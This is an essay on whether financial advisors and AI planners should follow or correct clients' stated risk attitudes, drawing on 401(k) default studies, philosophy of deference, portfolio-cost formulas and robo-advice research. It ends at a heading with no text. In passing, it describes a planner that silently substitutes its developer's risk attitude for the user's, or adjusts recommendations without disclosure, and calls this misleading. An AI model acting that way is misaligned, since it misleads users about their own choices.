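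People may also own no stocks because they never got around to buying any. *What Drives Investors' Portfolio Choices?* (Choukhmane and de Silva, 2024) measures this using records from 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that many American employers provide. Employers that enroll new staff automatically also choose a default fund for anyone who doesn't pick one.

Six firms in the data switched their default investment from a money market fund, which holds no stocks, to a target date fund, which holds a mix of stocks and bonds. Choukhmane and de Silva compared 1,086 employees who joined in the year before the switch with 1,321 who joined in the year after. If people avoid stocks because they dislike risk, those who started in the target date fund should have moved out.

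Only about 5% of the employees who started with stocks got rid of them. Among those who started in the money market fund, 42% moved into stocks within a year, and 78% held some after two years. Employees who leave a default show what they want, but those who stay in it might prefer either option. So the share who want at least some stocks after two years is between 78% and 95%.

A single estimate requires the further assumption that employees who never act want the same things as those who do. Under that assumption, the estimate is 94%, with an average preferred stock share of 76%. Nobody can test the assumption directly, but employees who waited up to eight years to act chose much the same portfolios as those who acted in their first year.

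Choukhmane and de Silva then fitted a model of saving over a lifetime to these choices. The model matched the choices with a γ of 2.54 and a cost of $156 each time an employee changes their investments. The $156 represents the time, effort and attention that the change takes, not a fee. A cost that small can lead people to put off a change for years, partly because someone who may soon change jobs loses little by waiting.

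The estimate of γ depends heavily on whether this cost is included. Without it, employees who had to sign up for the plan themselves appeared to have a γ of 19, and those whose employers enrolled them in a target date fund a γ of about 2. With the cost included, a single γ fitted both groups. Merton's formula, with the earlier figures, gives about 61% in stocks for a γ of 2.54 and about 8% for a γ of 19. An advisor who infers a client's risk tolerance from an old account could therefore be badly wrong.

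This is strong evidence that many people without stocks don't object to owning them, but much weaker evidence about someone who has said they do object, because the study contains no answers to questions about risk. The 5% who left stocks could be the people who would have answered "not willing to take any financial risks".

They probably aren't the only ones, though. The average SCF answer in 2007 was 1.72 on a scale that starts at 1, so at least 28% of respondents must have chosen the most cautious statement. If the employees were at all similar to the survey's respondents, most of those who would refuse risk on a form kept the stocks their employer had chosen. Some may have been happy with the stocks, but others may not have noticed they owned them.

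The sample was also mostly people on moderate incomes with a workplace plan, and Choukhmane and de Silva caution that loss aversion may be more important for others, such as the few high earners who own no stocks. Being content to hold some stocks is also not the same as agreeing to hold 76%.

### What this means for the two clients

The cautious saver may have a settled taste for owning no stocks, but that is probably not the most likely explanation for their answer. Most young employees in the default study preferred to hold more than 80% in stocks, and a false belief, a focus on single years or a slip could each produce the same answer on a form. The advisor can address all three by explaining what a stock fund is, showing the outcomes over 30 years and asking again. If the saver still says no, they have expressed a taste, and other people's preferences are no longer a good reason to doubt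 it.

The study is less useful for the bold near-retiree, because other people's average preference is a poor guide to what this client wants. Employees over 50 differed much more than the youngest ones in the share they preferred to hold in stocks. For this reason, a companion paper recommends more personalized products for older savers, according to MIT Sloan.

The near-retiree might believe that stocks always recover quickly, or might be trying to win back an earlier loss, and an advisor can correct either mistake without overriding a preference. But the near-retiree could also have a taste for risk. Buchak's theory allows people to give extra weight to good outcomes or to bad ones. With *r*(*p*) = √*p*, the coin flip between $50,000 and $100,000 is worth about $85,400, more than its average payout of $75,000. If the near-retiree feels that way and knows the odds, a 25% cap on stocks overrides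 a preference rather than correcting a mistake. The advisor should then explain that the reason for the cap is that the near-retiree can't afford the losses.

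## The argument for following the client's stated attitude

Suppose the cautious saver has learned what a stock fund is, has looked at the range of outcomes over 30 years, and still refuses to own any stocks. An advisor who thinks stocks would serve the saver better has to decide whose attitude to risk should shape the portfolio. The case for using the saver's attitude comes mostly from philosophers and economists who worry about paternalism.

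### Three views of taking risks for someone else

In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (Thoma, 2023), the philosopher Johanna Thoma starts from a medical choice. One treatment costs a patient two years of life for certain. Another has a 10% chance of costing 18 years and otherwise costs nothing. The gamble has the smaller average loss, 1.8 years, but a patient could sensibly choose either. Now suppose someone else has to choose, and knows how the patient feels about both the outcomes and the risk. Thoma distinguishes three views of what that person should do:

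- **Permissive:** they may use any reasonable attitude to risk, including their own.
- **Required:** they must use one particular attitude, such as risk neutrality or the most cautious reasonable attitude, whatever the patient's own is.
- **Deferential:** they should use the patient's attitude, or their best guess at it.

An advisor who follows a client's stated attitude defers to the client. Putting the well-informed saver into stocks despite the saver's stated attitude requires a justification from one of the other two views.

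Intuitions conflict, so they don't settle whether we must defer to a person's known attitude to risk. Lara Buchak finds it intuitive that we must, while the philosopher Luc Bovens thinks it "perfectly reasonable" to choose more cautiously for others than they would for themselves. People don't generally defer in practice, either. Thoma cites a 2020 meta-analysis by Polman and Wu, which found that people's predictions of what others would choose were only weakly related to the choices they made for them.

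### The premises

The argument for deference, put together from Thoma's paper and from Clatterbuck and colleagues, runs roughly as follows:

1. More than one attitude to risk is reasonable.
2. Which of these attitudes to live by is the client's decision.
3. An advisor acts as the client's representative.
4. An advisor who overrides the client's attitude without consent wrongs the client, even if the investment does well.
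5. So an advisor should base the portfolio on the client's attitude.

Few people deny that reasonable attitudes to risk differ. Even someone who rejects Buchak's theory and accepts only expected utility can allow γ to vary from person to person. But that doesn't mean every attitude is reasonable. Clatterbuck and colleagues draw a comparison with drivers, who can reasonably be more or less careful but can't reasonably drive 30 mph over the speed limit. A defender of deference can accept this and still ask the advisor to show that a particular client's attitude is unreasonable.

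A more practical difficulty is that a box ticked in a hurry may not express an attitude, which is what the premise concerns. The argument therefore gives much more support to following the answer a saver gives after an explanation and a second question than to following the first answer on a form.

One objection to leaving the decision to the client is that people hire advisors because advisors know more about how to reach a goal. If an attitude to risk is only a method of getting what one wants, perhaps the expert should choose the method. Thoma imagines a shopper who always takes the left-hand of two identical lettuces. Someone shopping for that person does nothing wrong by taking the other one.

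Defenders reply that an attitude to risk is more than a habit. It may be a character trait that matters to a person's identity, or something like a resolution about how to weigh the chances of good outcomes against the chances of bad ones. Thoma is not sure this is enough to justify following the client's attitude, because a cautious person might be happy for a bolder agent to act for them. That seems right, but such a client can say so, and an advisor who then takes more risk is still doing what the client wants.

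Bovens also objects that advisors have to live with having caused a loss, so an advisor might refuse to be responsible for a disaster that the client would have been willing to risk. Thoma replies that if advisors may choose the attitude to risk, it is unclear why they may only be more cautious than the client. The same freedom would let an advisor push the saver into stocks.

### Representatives and tools

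Whether an advisor is a representative depends on the job. Clatterbuck and colleagues count lawyers and personal assistants as representatives because they act in a client's place and others treat their actions as the client's own. Doctors and travel agents also serve a client's interests, but they are not representatives in this sense.

Whether an AI should defer to its user's attitude to risk may depend on whether it is a proxy agent or an off-the-shelf tool. A proxy copies its user's attitude, so users could predict its choices by asking what they themselves would do. Developers set a tool's attitude, and users would control it by choosing among several versions with published track records. Clatterbuck and colleagues think deference is the most plausible rule for a proxy, but find it unclear which rule suits a tool.

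Their model for a tool is a menu of portfolios that Charles Schwab published, with 30%, 60% or 80% in stocks. Between 1970 and 2014, the largest losses on these portfolios would have been 14%, 32% and 44%. A client can choose from this menu with a fair idea of the risks, but it offers the saver no portfolio without stocks.

Most robo-advisors look more like a menu of options than a representative, even though they trade on the client's behalf. An AI planner that only makes recommendations is even less like a representative, since the client can ignore it. The premise that an advisor represents the client is therefore doubtful for many current systems.

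Philosophy and Medicine's *Should doctors take more risks when treating risk seeking patients* summarizes an argument by Nicholas Makins that medical decisions should take account of patients' attitudes to risk as well as their preferences about outcomes. If that is true of doctors, it could also be true of financial tools. A planner also gives a saver a misleading answer if it replaces their attitude to risk with its developer's without saying so, even if it can't place trades.

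### A gamble that pays off

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a fairly cautious client whose advisor secretly makes an extremely risky bet with the client's retirement savings. The client could have lost everything, but the bet wins and leaves them with slightly more than a safer investment would have. Has the client lost anything they value?

The answer depends on why attitudes to risk matter. On the instrumental view, an attitude to risk is a strategy for getting other things, such as money. The client wanted money and got it, so on this view they lost nothing. On the intrinsic view, people also care about the risks themselves. The client disliked having their savings put in danger, so the advisor's bet went against something they cared about, whether or not it paid off.

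An example in the same paper shows why the intrinsic view is attractive. Two travelers, Pat and Matt, hate waiting at airports equally and hate missing flights equally, but Pat arrives three hours early and Matt arrives one hour early. Intuitively, Pat minds the wait less because it makes the trip less risky. If so, the risk is part of what Pat cares about.

Thoma argues that much of the case for deference depends on whether people value safety for itself or only as a means to other goals. If they value it for itself, any reason to respect their wishes about outcomes is also a reason to respect their wishes about risk. If safety is only a means, an advisor who pursues the client's goals with a different reasonable strategy is still acting for the client's good. The remaining reason to defer is respect for the client's autonomy, and Thoma doubts that this always extends to a person's choice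 of means. The same person may have both attitudes, and an advisor would have trouble telling them apart.

The instrumental view doesn't excuse the secret bet. The advisor could not have known it would win, and exposing someone to an unreasonable chance of ruin is reckless even when they escape it. But this criticism would not apply to an advisor who moved 39% of the saver's $60,000 from cash into stocks, because that is a much better investment than the bet and the saver could not lose everything.

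Both cases lack consent. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish whether the client lost something of value from the broader question of whether the advisor wronged them. Managing someone's money in a way they have refused can be wrong even if it makes them richer, much as it is wrong to borrow a neighbor's car without asking, even if you return it with a full tank. They add that strong enough reasons can outweigh this objection. So the premise that overriding a client wrongs them is plausible, but it doesn't show that the wrong always outweighs the money gained.

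### Is there a true attitude to recover?

An advisor who wants to correct the saver may deny overriding anyone, because the saver's "true" preference is to hold some stocks. Many behavioral economists measure welfare this way, treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and trying to work out what the person would have chosen with full information, attention and self-control.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this method assumes a perfectly rational person inside the ordinary one, and that psychology offers no evidence that such a person exists. They discuss an experiment in which students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. The difference looks irrational, but the experiment doesn't show which price is the mistake.

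The saver's case could be similar. Someone who refuses stocks when looking at one-year returns but accepts them when looking at 30-year returns has given two answers, and the one the advisor prefers isn't necessarily the true one. Infante and colleagues also reject the idea that people who make the usual choices in Allais's puzzle must have misjudged the odds, since the experimenters tell them the odds.

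The economist Robert Sugden argues in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* that a policy meant to correct people's errors has to start with errors they would acknowledge. Most people will admit that they don't read all the small print in an insurance contract, so they might welcome a regulator that makes the important clauses stand out. They may not agree, though, that they pay too little attention to fuel costs when buying a car. On this view, an advisor should point out what looks like a mistake and let the saver decide whether it is one.

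The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel have a more modest method of behavioral welfare economics that avoids some of this criticism. They set aside only the choices that people make while misunderstanding their options. If the remaining choices conflict, the method leaves open which option is better for the person. Thoma (2021) defends this approach in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, arguing that a preference can be someone's own if they would reach it by well-informed reasoning from what they already care about, even if no inner rational person holds it now.

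Sugden accepts the method in easy cases. Someone who picks a yellow box thinking it holds bananas, having forgotten that it contains pears, has made a mistake. Sugden objects to using the method in a harder case, where people who don't understand compound interest value the same investment differently when they see its annual return instead of its final payout. Bernheim and colleagues treat the valuation based on the payout as correct. Sugden replies that the two descriptions are equally accurate, like descriptions in two languages.

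Bernheim's position seems stronger. A saver who can't work out how much an investment will be worth after 30 years at a 5% annual return is missing a fact about the investment. That justifies showing them the final sum, but not choosing stocks for them if they still don't want stocks after seeing it.

In the newest challenge to correction, *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) accepts that rational people have consistent preferences but points out that an inconsistent person can usually become consistent in more than one way. Someone who makes the usual choices in Allais's puzzle could resolve the conflict between them by becoming more cautious in one choice or bolder in the other. Thoma suspects that often no psychological fact determines which change would be truer to that person.

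Like the earlier suggestion that people construct a preference when asked for one, this weakens any claim that the saver's original answer reflected a settled attitude. The advisor would do best to help the saver form a view, and then to follow that view because the saver has decided on it, not because the saver held it all along.

### Three hard cases

Unlimited deference would put 77% of the bold near-retiree's money in stocks. Some defenders avoid this by exempting choices that clearly go against a person's own interests. An adviser could also ask what outcomes the client cares about. A near-retiree who wants growth may also say that having to sell their house would be a disaster. If a 31% loss would force a sale, the client's own priorities support holding less in stocks.

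But suppose the near-retiree understands all this and still wants 77%. Respect for the client's attitude is then no reason for a cap, and a regulator or firm that imposes one needs another justification, such as protecting people from ruin. Even protection from ruin may not justify a cap in every case. Thoma discusses an argument by the philosopher Hecht that taking a risk for a vulnerable person can be permissible if it gives them a chance at a minimally decent life. A near-retiree has good reason to gamble if their savings won't cover basic bills when held in cash but might if stocks do well.

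A client can also have wishes that no portfolio satisfies. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe someone who is cautious about both short-term losses and having too little at retirement. Suppose the saver wants no losing years but also wants at least $100,000, in today's money, after 30 years. Cash would avoid the losing years but fall well short of the goal. Under the same assumptions as before, putting 39% in stocks would give their $60,000 about a 78% chance of reaching $100,000, but the portfolio would lose value in roughly one year in three.

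An advisor who wants to follow the client must still decide which of the client's wishes to follow. In *Better Off, as Judged by Themselves*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2017) distinguishes people who have a clear earlier preference, people with a self-control problem, and people who would be content with more than one result. If a client admits to panicking in every downturn and asks for help staying invested, an advisor who makes selling harder is following the client's wishes. If a client would be content with either of two portfolios, the client's later judgment gives no basis for choosing between them, so the advisor should ask the client to choose.

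Couples are harder still. If one partner's γ is 10 and the other's is 2, they want 15% and 77% in stocks, and no single portfolio follows both. Separate accounts seem to solve the problem, but they can produce odd results. Suppose Carla is very cautious, Dev likes risk, and an advisor can offer them two plans that depend on the same coin flip. The first of each pair of figures is the result for heads:

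| Plan | Carla's account | Dev's account | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50,000 either way | $100,000 or $0 | $150,000 or $50,000 |
| B | $102,000 or $2,000 | $52,000 either way | $154,000 or $54,000 |

Carla prefers plan A because it guarantees her account $50,000, and Dev prefers it because it offers a chance at $100,000. An advisor who defers to both must choose A. But plan B leaves the couple $4,000 richer however the coin lands. Thoma reviews results by Blessenohl and other theorists showing that such conflicts arise generally when a decision-maker respects different people's attitudes to risk.

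How bad this is depends on whether the couple share their money. If they share everything, both should care about the total, and they will probably both choose B once the advisor points this out. If they keep their money apart, plan A is a sensible choice, because the larger total doesn't help Carla when tails leaves her with $2,000.

### Limits that defenders accept

Deference requires knowing the client's attitude, and an AI planner often hasn't asked. In finance, asking is usually the simplest remedy. For cases where the attitude is unknown, Buchak has proposed using the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. In her example, a carpool driver who finds that the rear seatbelts are broken needs the passengers' permission to drive anyway, but doesn't need it to repair the seatbelts and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues answer that a client whose planner is too cautious also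 has a complaint, because the client loses a chance of something they value. Their objection is persuasive for retirement savings, where decades of excess caution can cost as much as a market crash. Buchak (2026) has since proposed a single framework for both known and unknown attitudes, which treats risking another person's welfare much like dividing benefits and burdens among several people.

Critics of the idea of "true" preferences also accept that some choices are plain mistakes. Infante and colleagues give the example of households that overpay for the same energy because the tariffs are confusing. An advisor could likewise move a client from an expensive index fund to a cheaper, otherwise identical one without questioning the client's attitude to risk.

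Deference doesn't oblige an advisor to carry out every instruction. Clatterbuck and colleagues observe that a financial advisor can't stop a client from putting all their savings into crypto, but doesn't have to help. They describe "deference with guardrails", in which an AI system follows the user's risk attitude unless that attitude is unreasonable. They doubt that a developer could responsibly offer an assistant that would put everything into lottery tickets.

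They suggest that developers consider limits on caution as well as boldness. A limit on caution would be harder to defend in the saver's case, since the saver can't be ruined by holding cash and can still buy stocks next year.

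## The argument for correcting the client's stated attitude

Following a client's answer respects the client only if the answer reflects what the client wants. The cautious saver's refusal may come from a false belief, which the saver will probably still hold next year. An advisor who suspects this has an argument for acting on a better estimate of the saver's attitude. It rests on four claims:

- The client's stated attitude is partly error.
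- The advisor can tell which part is error.
- A portfolio built on the error leaves the client worse off by the client's own standards.
- Clients can trust the advisor to act on its estimate and not in its own interest.

Few people dispute that stated attitudes contain error, since false beliefs, narrow framing and careless mistakes can all lead a client to the same answer. The argument's other claims are harder to defend.

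### Telling the error from the attitude

An advisor could learn about clients' risk tolerance from their choices as well as their statements. *Robo-advising* (Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that sometimes asks the client to pick a portfolio and estimates the client's risk aversion, γ, from the choice. Choosing takes the client's time, so the algorithm asks only when a better estimate is worth that time. In simulations, the algorithm got better results for clients than they got by choosing for themselves, even when choosing took no time, because it averaged out their occasional mistakes.

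In the model, clients are right on average. That assumption fits someone whose choices vary with mood, but not a saver who picks cash every time because he believes stock funds regularly go to zero. Alsabah and colleagues say they could extend the model to clients who consistently misjudge their own risk aversion. The advisor would then presumably need other evidence of how large the misjudgment is.

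Recent market returns can distort a client's stated risk tolerance. Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou (2019), in *Personalized Robo-Advising*, model a client who exaggerates her risk aversion after bad returns and understates it after good ones. An advisor who asks her very often picks up these temporary shifts, while one who asks rarely misses real changes in her life. The best interval between questions is longer for clients whose answers swing more with the market.

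Other people's choices are also evidence. In the study of workplace retirement plans described earlier, Choukhmane and de Silva estimate that the average preferred equity share is at least 39%, even without assuming anything about the employees who never made a choice. But an average is weak evidence about a client who has said no to stocks. An advisor can reasonably discount an answer given the week after a crash, but has to ask the client to find out whether a false belief is behind it.

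### What each error would cost the saver

Even an unsure advisor can compare the cost of correcting wrongly with the cost of following wrongly. Elm Wealth's *Merton Share Derivations* (2024) gives the value of a portfolio to a client with coefficient γ as a guaranteed return the client would consider equally good:

**value = safe rate + w × (extra return of stocks) − ½γσ²w²**

Here *w* is the equity share and σ is the volatility of stocks. The value is highest at the share Merton's formula recommends, *w\**, where the extra return equals γσ²*w\**. Substituting that into the expression and subtracting the value at *w* from the value at *w\** leaves:

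**yearly cost of holding the wrong share = ½γσ²(w − w\*)²**

The loss grows with the square of the error, so it is four times as large for a portfolio 20 points off as for one 10 points off. The calculation uses the client's own γ, so it measures the loss by the client's standards.

Suppose stocks have an extra return of 5% and a volatility of 18%, as before, and the saver's true γ is either 4 or 10. An advisor who follows the saver's answer puts 4% in stocks, about what language models recommended for people who refused all risk. An advisor who corrects the answer puts in 39%, the right share if γ is 4.

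| Share in stocks | Yearly cost if the true γ is 4 | Yearly cost if the true γ is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (following) | 0.77% | 0.21% |
| 22% (partial correction) | 0.18% | 0.07% |
| 39% (full correction) | 0 | 0.87% |

Following the answer costs a saver with a γ of 4 about $460 a year on $60,000, while correcting it costs a saver with a γ of 10 about $520. Full correction gains 0.77 points for the first saver and loses 0.66 for the second, so it is worthwhile only if the advisor thinks a γ of 4 is more than about 46% likely.

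That threshold is low because 4% in stocks suits neither kind of saver. If the alternative to 39% were 15%, the right share for a γ of 10, the advisor would need to be 71% sure. In both columns, a partial correction does better than following the client's stated attitude, and 22% is the best single choice when the two values of γ are equally likely. The language models that were warned about noisy answers also happened to recommend 22% on average.

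These results assume that the saver wants at least some stocks. With a γ of 20, the ideal share is about 8%, and holding 22% in stocks would cost the saver 0.67% a year, while holding 4% would cost 0.04%. Someone who wants no stocks, as Buchak's theory can allow, loses from any correction. Before the advisor has explained anything, 46% seems easy to reach, given how many employees kept the stocks their employers chose for them, but it seems much harder once the saver has seen the 30-year outcomes and refused again.

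The case for correction is stronger for the bold near-retiree. If this client's answer implies a γ of 2 but the true figure is 4, holding 77% in stocks costs 0.96% a year. If the answer is accurate, cutting the stock share to 39% costs 0.48%. The allocation is off by the same amount in both cases, but the error hurts a cautious person more than a bold one. Correction is therefore the better choice if a γ of 4 is more than one-third likely, even before the advisor considers that this client can't afford the losses.

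### Disputed return forecasts

The calculation also depends on a forecast of the extra return on stocks. *Portfolio Choice with CRRA Utility (Merton-Samuelson)* notes that some researchers, using data from more countries and longer periods, consider a figure as low as 3% plausible.

At 3%, the right share in stocks falls from 39% to 23% for a γ of 4, and from 15% to 9% for a γ of 10. An advisor who expects 5% and moves the saver to 39% would therefore put too much in stocks, even if right about the saver's attitude. That move would be better than holding 4% in stocks only if a γ of 4 were at least about 94% likely.

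An advisor that follows the client's answer still needs a forecast of stock returns to turn that answer into a percentage of stocks, but a wrong forecast does little damage when the client holds few stocks. Correcting the answer toward more stocks exposes the client to the advisor's mistakes about markets as well as its mistakes about the client. This is a good reason to use a low forecast and correct only part of the way.

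### Ten weeks with and without a robo-advisor

The best controlled evidence that automated advice helps comes from Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026), in *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*. They recruited 1,000 people in the UK, measured each person's attitude to risk with a choice among five lotteries, and invited them to manage an imaginary £50 for ten weeks. About 740 took part, and 100 of them, chosen at random, received the final value of their portfolio in real money.

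Participants could hold a cash-like asset that lost 10% a week or up to three risky ones. Two of the risky assets did well in opposite circumstances, so holding equal amounts of both removed much of the risk. The third looked attractive but was always worse than a mixture of the others. One group had no help. Another received a weekly recommendation, which an algorithm calculated from the participant's lottery choice. For the remaining group, the algorithm carried out its recommendation unless the participant overrode it.

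| | No advice | Advice only | Automatic implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss compared with the ideal portfolio | £10.00 | £5.37 | £2.55 |
| Held only the cash-like asset in the final week | 38% | 25% | 0.4% |
| Balanced the two opposite assets correctly | 22% | 48% | 95% |
| Adjusted the portfolio in the right direction | 19% | 40% | 90% |

On a £50 stake, the advice itself was worth £4.63, and carrying it out automatically added another £2.82, for a total of almost £7.50. Participants didn't always appreciate the help. One liked the inferior asset so much that they wrote to the researchers, "I'll be overruling the bot from now on unless it changes its tune."

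But the algorithm followed each person's measured attitude, so the gains came almost entirely from better execution. It came closest to correcting anyone with the participants who chose the one lottery without risk. That choice is consistent with any high γ, and Lambrecht and colleagues assigned these people a γ of 3, a decision they call somewhat arbitrary. The algorithm put 2% of their money in risky assets at first and 7% later.

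The drop in all-cash portfolios is also less relevant to the saver than it looks. Participants without automatic implementation started entirely in the cash-like asset and stayed there if they did nothing, so some of the 38% may never have made a choice. Given the experiment's returns, someone with a γ of 2 who held only that asset for all ten weeks would have lost less than £1 compared with the ideal portfolio. The large average losses must have come mostly from less risk-averse people who stayed in cash, or from people who held the risky assets in bad combinations. Lambrecht and colleagues warn against treating the size of the gains as a prediction for real markets.

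### Gains that leave the client's attitude alone

Research on real investors supports the same conclusion. Nearly everyone who dislikes risk would accept less of it for the same expected return, whatever their γ. An advisor who lowers risk in this way through diversification corrects the client's portfolio without correcting their attitude to risk.

D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2018), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising*, studied an Indian brokerage's tool that calculated a better mix of stocks for clients and let them make all the trades with one click. To separate the tool's effect from differences in who chose to use it, they compared clients who answered a promotional phone call and tried the tool with clients who missed a call on the same day. Those who had owned only a few stocks ended up with less volatile portfolios and better returns. Those who already owned more than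 ten traded more and paid more in fees, but their average returns barely changed. Both groups still made common mistakes, such as selling winners too early and buying whatever had just risen, but less often.

*The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising* (Rossi and Utkus, 2024) followed more than 55,000 people who had managed their own investments before joining Vanguard's service, which combines software with human advisors. The share of their wealth in index funds rose from 46% to 81%, and their Sharpe ratio, the extra return per unit of volatility, rose by 16%. The ratio improved because total risk fell by 16%, while expected returns fell only slightly. The part of risk that diversification removes fell by 28%. Average fund fees fell from 0.23% to 0.10%, but most clients also paid 0.30% for the advice, so their total costs probably rose. Rossi and Utkus present these results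 as descriptive, not causal, because clients chose when to join.

The average equity share rose only from 56% to 59%, but many clients' shares changed much more, in both directions. Before joining, the middle 80% of clients held between 25% and 100% in stocks, and afterward between 40% and 85%. An earlier analysis, *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?* (Rossi and Utkus, 2020), found that the service raised the equity share by about 30 percentage points for clients with no stocks and lowered it by about 30 for those who held only stocks. On average, the share rose by almost 15 points for clients under 40 and fell by about 12 for those over 60. A correcting advisor would move the two example clients in the same directions.

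It is unclear whether the service corrected anyone's attitude. It asked clients about their risk tolerance, and each client accepted a plan before trading began, so some who had owned no stocks may have wanted them all along. But the narrower range could also mean the service ignored real differences between people. Jensen and Nielsen (2016), in *How suboptimal are linear sharing rules?*, show that investors with different attitudes to risk can lose a lot when they must share one portfolio. By the cost formula, a client with a γ of 10 and 40% in stocks would lose about 1% a year, which could easily outweigh the benefit of better diversification.

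Reher and Sokolinski (2024), in *Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management*, come closest to measuring the two kinds of gain separately. When the robo-advisor Wealthfront cut its minimum deposit from $5,000 to $500, the share of new clients from the middle of the US wealth distribution roughly doubled. Using a lifetime savings model, they estimate that access was worth 0.8% of lifetime consumption to the new clients. They then removed the service's advantages one at a time. Removing either its better diversification or its exposure to bonds made the gain 70% smaller, while removing the difference in stock market exposure barely changed it.

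This is good evidence that execution matters more than the equity share, but only for people like these clients, many of whom already owned stocks. The saver owns none and could gain much more from a higher share, though much of that gain depends on execution. *Down or Out* (Calvet, Campbell and Sodini, 2007) used tax records covering every household in Sweden and found that people who stayed out of stocks would probably diversify badly if they bought some. Accounting for this reduced the estimated loss from staying out by almost half. An advisor who persuades the saver to buy stocks but leaves the saver to pick them might therefore deliver little more than half of the benefit.

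### Conflicts of interest

Even an advisor who estimates the saver's attitude well may have reasons not to use that estimate honestly. Reher and Sokolinski cite research showing that human advisors pander to their clients' biases and recommend inferior products that pay them commissions. A robo-advisor applies the same rules to everyone, and Bianchi and Brière suggest that verifiable procedures like these may limit biased advice.

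Few outsiders can verify robo-advisors' methods because, as Lambrecht and colleagues observe, most robo-advisors keep them private. D'Acunto and colleagues point out that software can also inherit the conflicts of interest of the firm that builds it. Schwab's robo-advisor, for example, consistently applied its rule for how much of a portfolio to hold in cash, and Schwab's affiliated bank profited from that cash.

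Correction makes such conflicts harder to catch. A regulator can compare a portfolio with the client's answer, but if the advisor has replaced that answer with an estimate, the regulator has to judge the estimate as well. A firm could make the estimate easier to judge by publishing its rule in advance and recording both the client's answer and the corrected figure. A useful test would be whether the corrections ever reduce the firm's income, since a firm whose corrections always increase it is probably not correcting mistakes.

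### When clients abandon the portfolio

A correction also fails if the client sells after a crash. Suppose an advisor moves the saver from 4% to 39% in stocks without persuading them, and stocks then fall 40%. The saver loses about $9,300 instead of about $1,000, sells everything and never invests again.

On the earlier figures, each extra dollar in stocks earns an average of 5 cents a year more than cash and loses 40 cents in such a crash, so earning back the loss takes about eight years of average returns, before compounding. A saver who sells in a crash during the first eight years will usually end up worse off than if the advisor had followed the original answer. A smaller correction puts less money at stake, but earning back the loss still takes about eight years.

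Some evidence suggests that people turn against an algorithm after losses. In the ten-week experiment, participants with automatic implementation moved further from the recommended portfolio after a week in which every risky asset lost money. Capponi and colleagues expect clients who distrust algorithms to forgive a robo-advisor less readily than a human for losses that follow unwelcome advice. But Rossi and Utkus found that the clients who benefited most from Vanguard's service were the least likely to leave it, although those clients joined between 2015 and 2017, when there was no crash to test whether they would stay.

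Capponi and colleagues also consider an advisor who resists a client's wish to sell in a recession. In their model, stocks offer a better reward for risk in recessions, so keeping or increasing the client's holding improves the Sharpe ratio. Cutting the holding does more harm than an equal increase does good. They suggest keeping the same percentage in stocks throughout.

This seems sensible for someone who is panicking, but the Sharpe ratio isn't the client's own standard. If the recession has really made the client more risk averse, as the Italian bank study suggests can happen, the client may now want a smaller holding, even if it earns less for each unit of risk.

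### Information, warning, default and refusal

So far, correction has meant replacing the client's portfolio, but an advisor can do much less than that. The options differ in how much a client must do to keep the original choice:

| Form of correction | Cautious saver | Bold near-retiree | To keep the original choice, the client must |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | See the range of outcomes over 30 years | See what a 40% fall would do to retirement income | Do nothing |
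| Warning | Hear that cash will probably miss the savings goal | Hear that 77% in stocks doesn't fit their finances | Confirm the choice |
| Default | Start with 22% in stocks | Start with 25% in stocks | Change the setting |
| Refusal | Find that the advisor won't manage an all-cash account | Find that the advisor won't manage 77% in stocks | Go elsewhere |

Giving the client information needs the least justification. If the saver really has a γ of 10, looking at a chart of 30-year outcomes takes a few minutes, whereas holding an unwanted 39% in stocks costs them 0.87% a year. A warning is only slightly more intrusive, as long as it is accurate and the client can dismiss it.

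The experiment shows that defaults are far more powerful. Participants could override them, and about a third of those who visited the platform under automatic implementation changed the algorithm's plan. But staying in a default is weak evidence of consent. Choukhmane and de Silva caution that steering people into funds with stocks could help those who have stayed out through inertia but harm those who strongly dislike losses. A default therefore makes most sense for clients who haven't expressed a view. If a saver has refused stocks in writing, a default into stocks comes close to ignoring the refusal, and EU rules would not allow the advisor to recommend it.

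Adjusting a recommendation to account for noisy answers without telling the client is worse than setting a default, because the client doesn't know there is anything to change. If the planner explains the adjustment, it becomes a recommendation the client can reject.

An adviser can refuse to accommodate the way a client makes decisions, as well as the portfolio the client wants. Capponi and colleagues quote a Wealthfront policy that allowed clients to change their risk score once a month and encouraged anyone who attempted more than three changes in a year to try another investment manager. The policy protects clients from acting on their moods without restricting the level of risk they choose, though it could inconvenience someone with good reasons for repeated changes, such as losing a job and then having a child.

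If an advisor refuses to manage a portfolio with 77% in stocks, the near-retiree can still buy the same funds elsewhere, but must first pause and decide again. Refusing to manage the saver's all-cash account would achieve very little, because the saver can keep the same cash in a bank.

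## Whether an advisor can stay neutral

The way an advisor asks questions and presents information changes what clients decide, even if the advisor then applies whatever they choose. This neutral approach is appealing because it seems to avoid both the risk of acting on a mistake by following the cautious saver's answer and the risk of overriding a real preference by correcting it.

### Four things to be neutral about

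An advisor can be neutral in one way but not in another. A question is neutral if it doesn't push the client toward a cautious or bold answer, and information is neutral if it favors neither stocks nor cash. A default is neutral if it gives no portfolio an advantage among clients who do nothing. Being neutral about the outcome means having no stake in which portfolio the client ends up with. An advisor with no such stake can still, for example, write a leading question.

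A neutral default is probably impossible, because the money has to be somewhere. In the workplace plans described earlier, the default strongly affected whether new employees held stocks a year later. A firm can refuse to open an account until the client picks a portfolio, but until then the money stays where it was. The saver's money is probably in a bank, so doing nothing results in the all-cash portfolio.

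An advisor can be partly neutral about the outcome. A firm that charges the same fee whatever the client holds has no financial reason to prefer 39% in stocks to 4%, but a firm that charges a percentage of the assets it manages still gains when the saver moves cash from a bank into an account it manages. Suitability rules also require advisors to care about some outcomes, regardless of what the client wants.

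### How the order of the answers changes them

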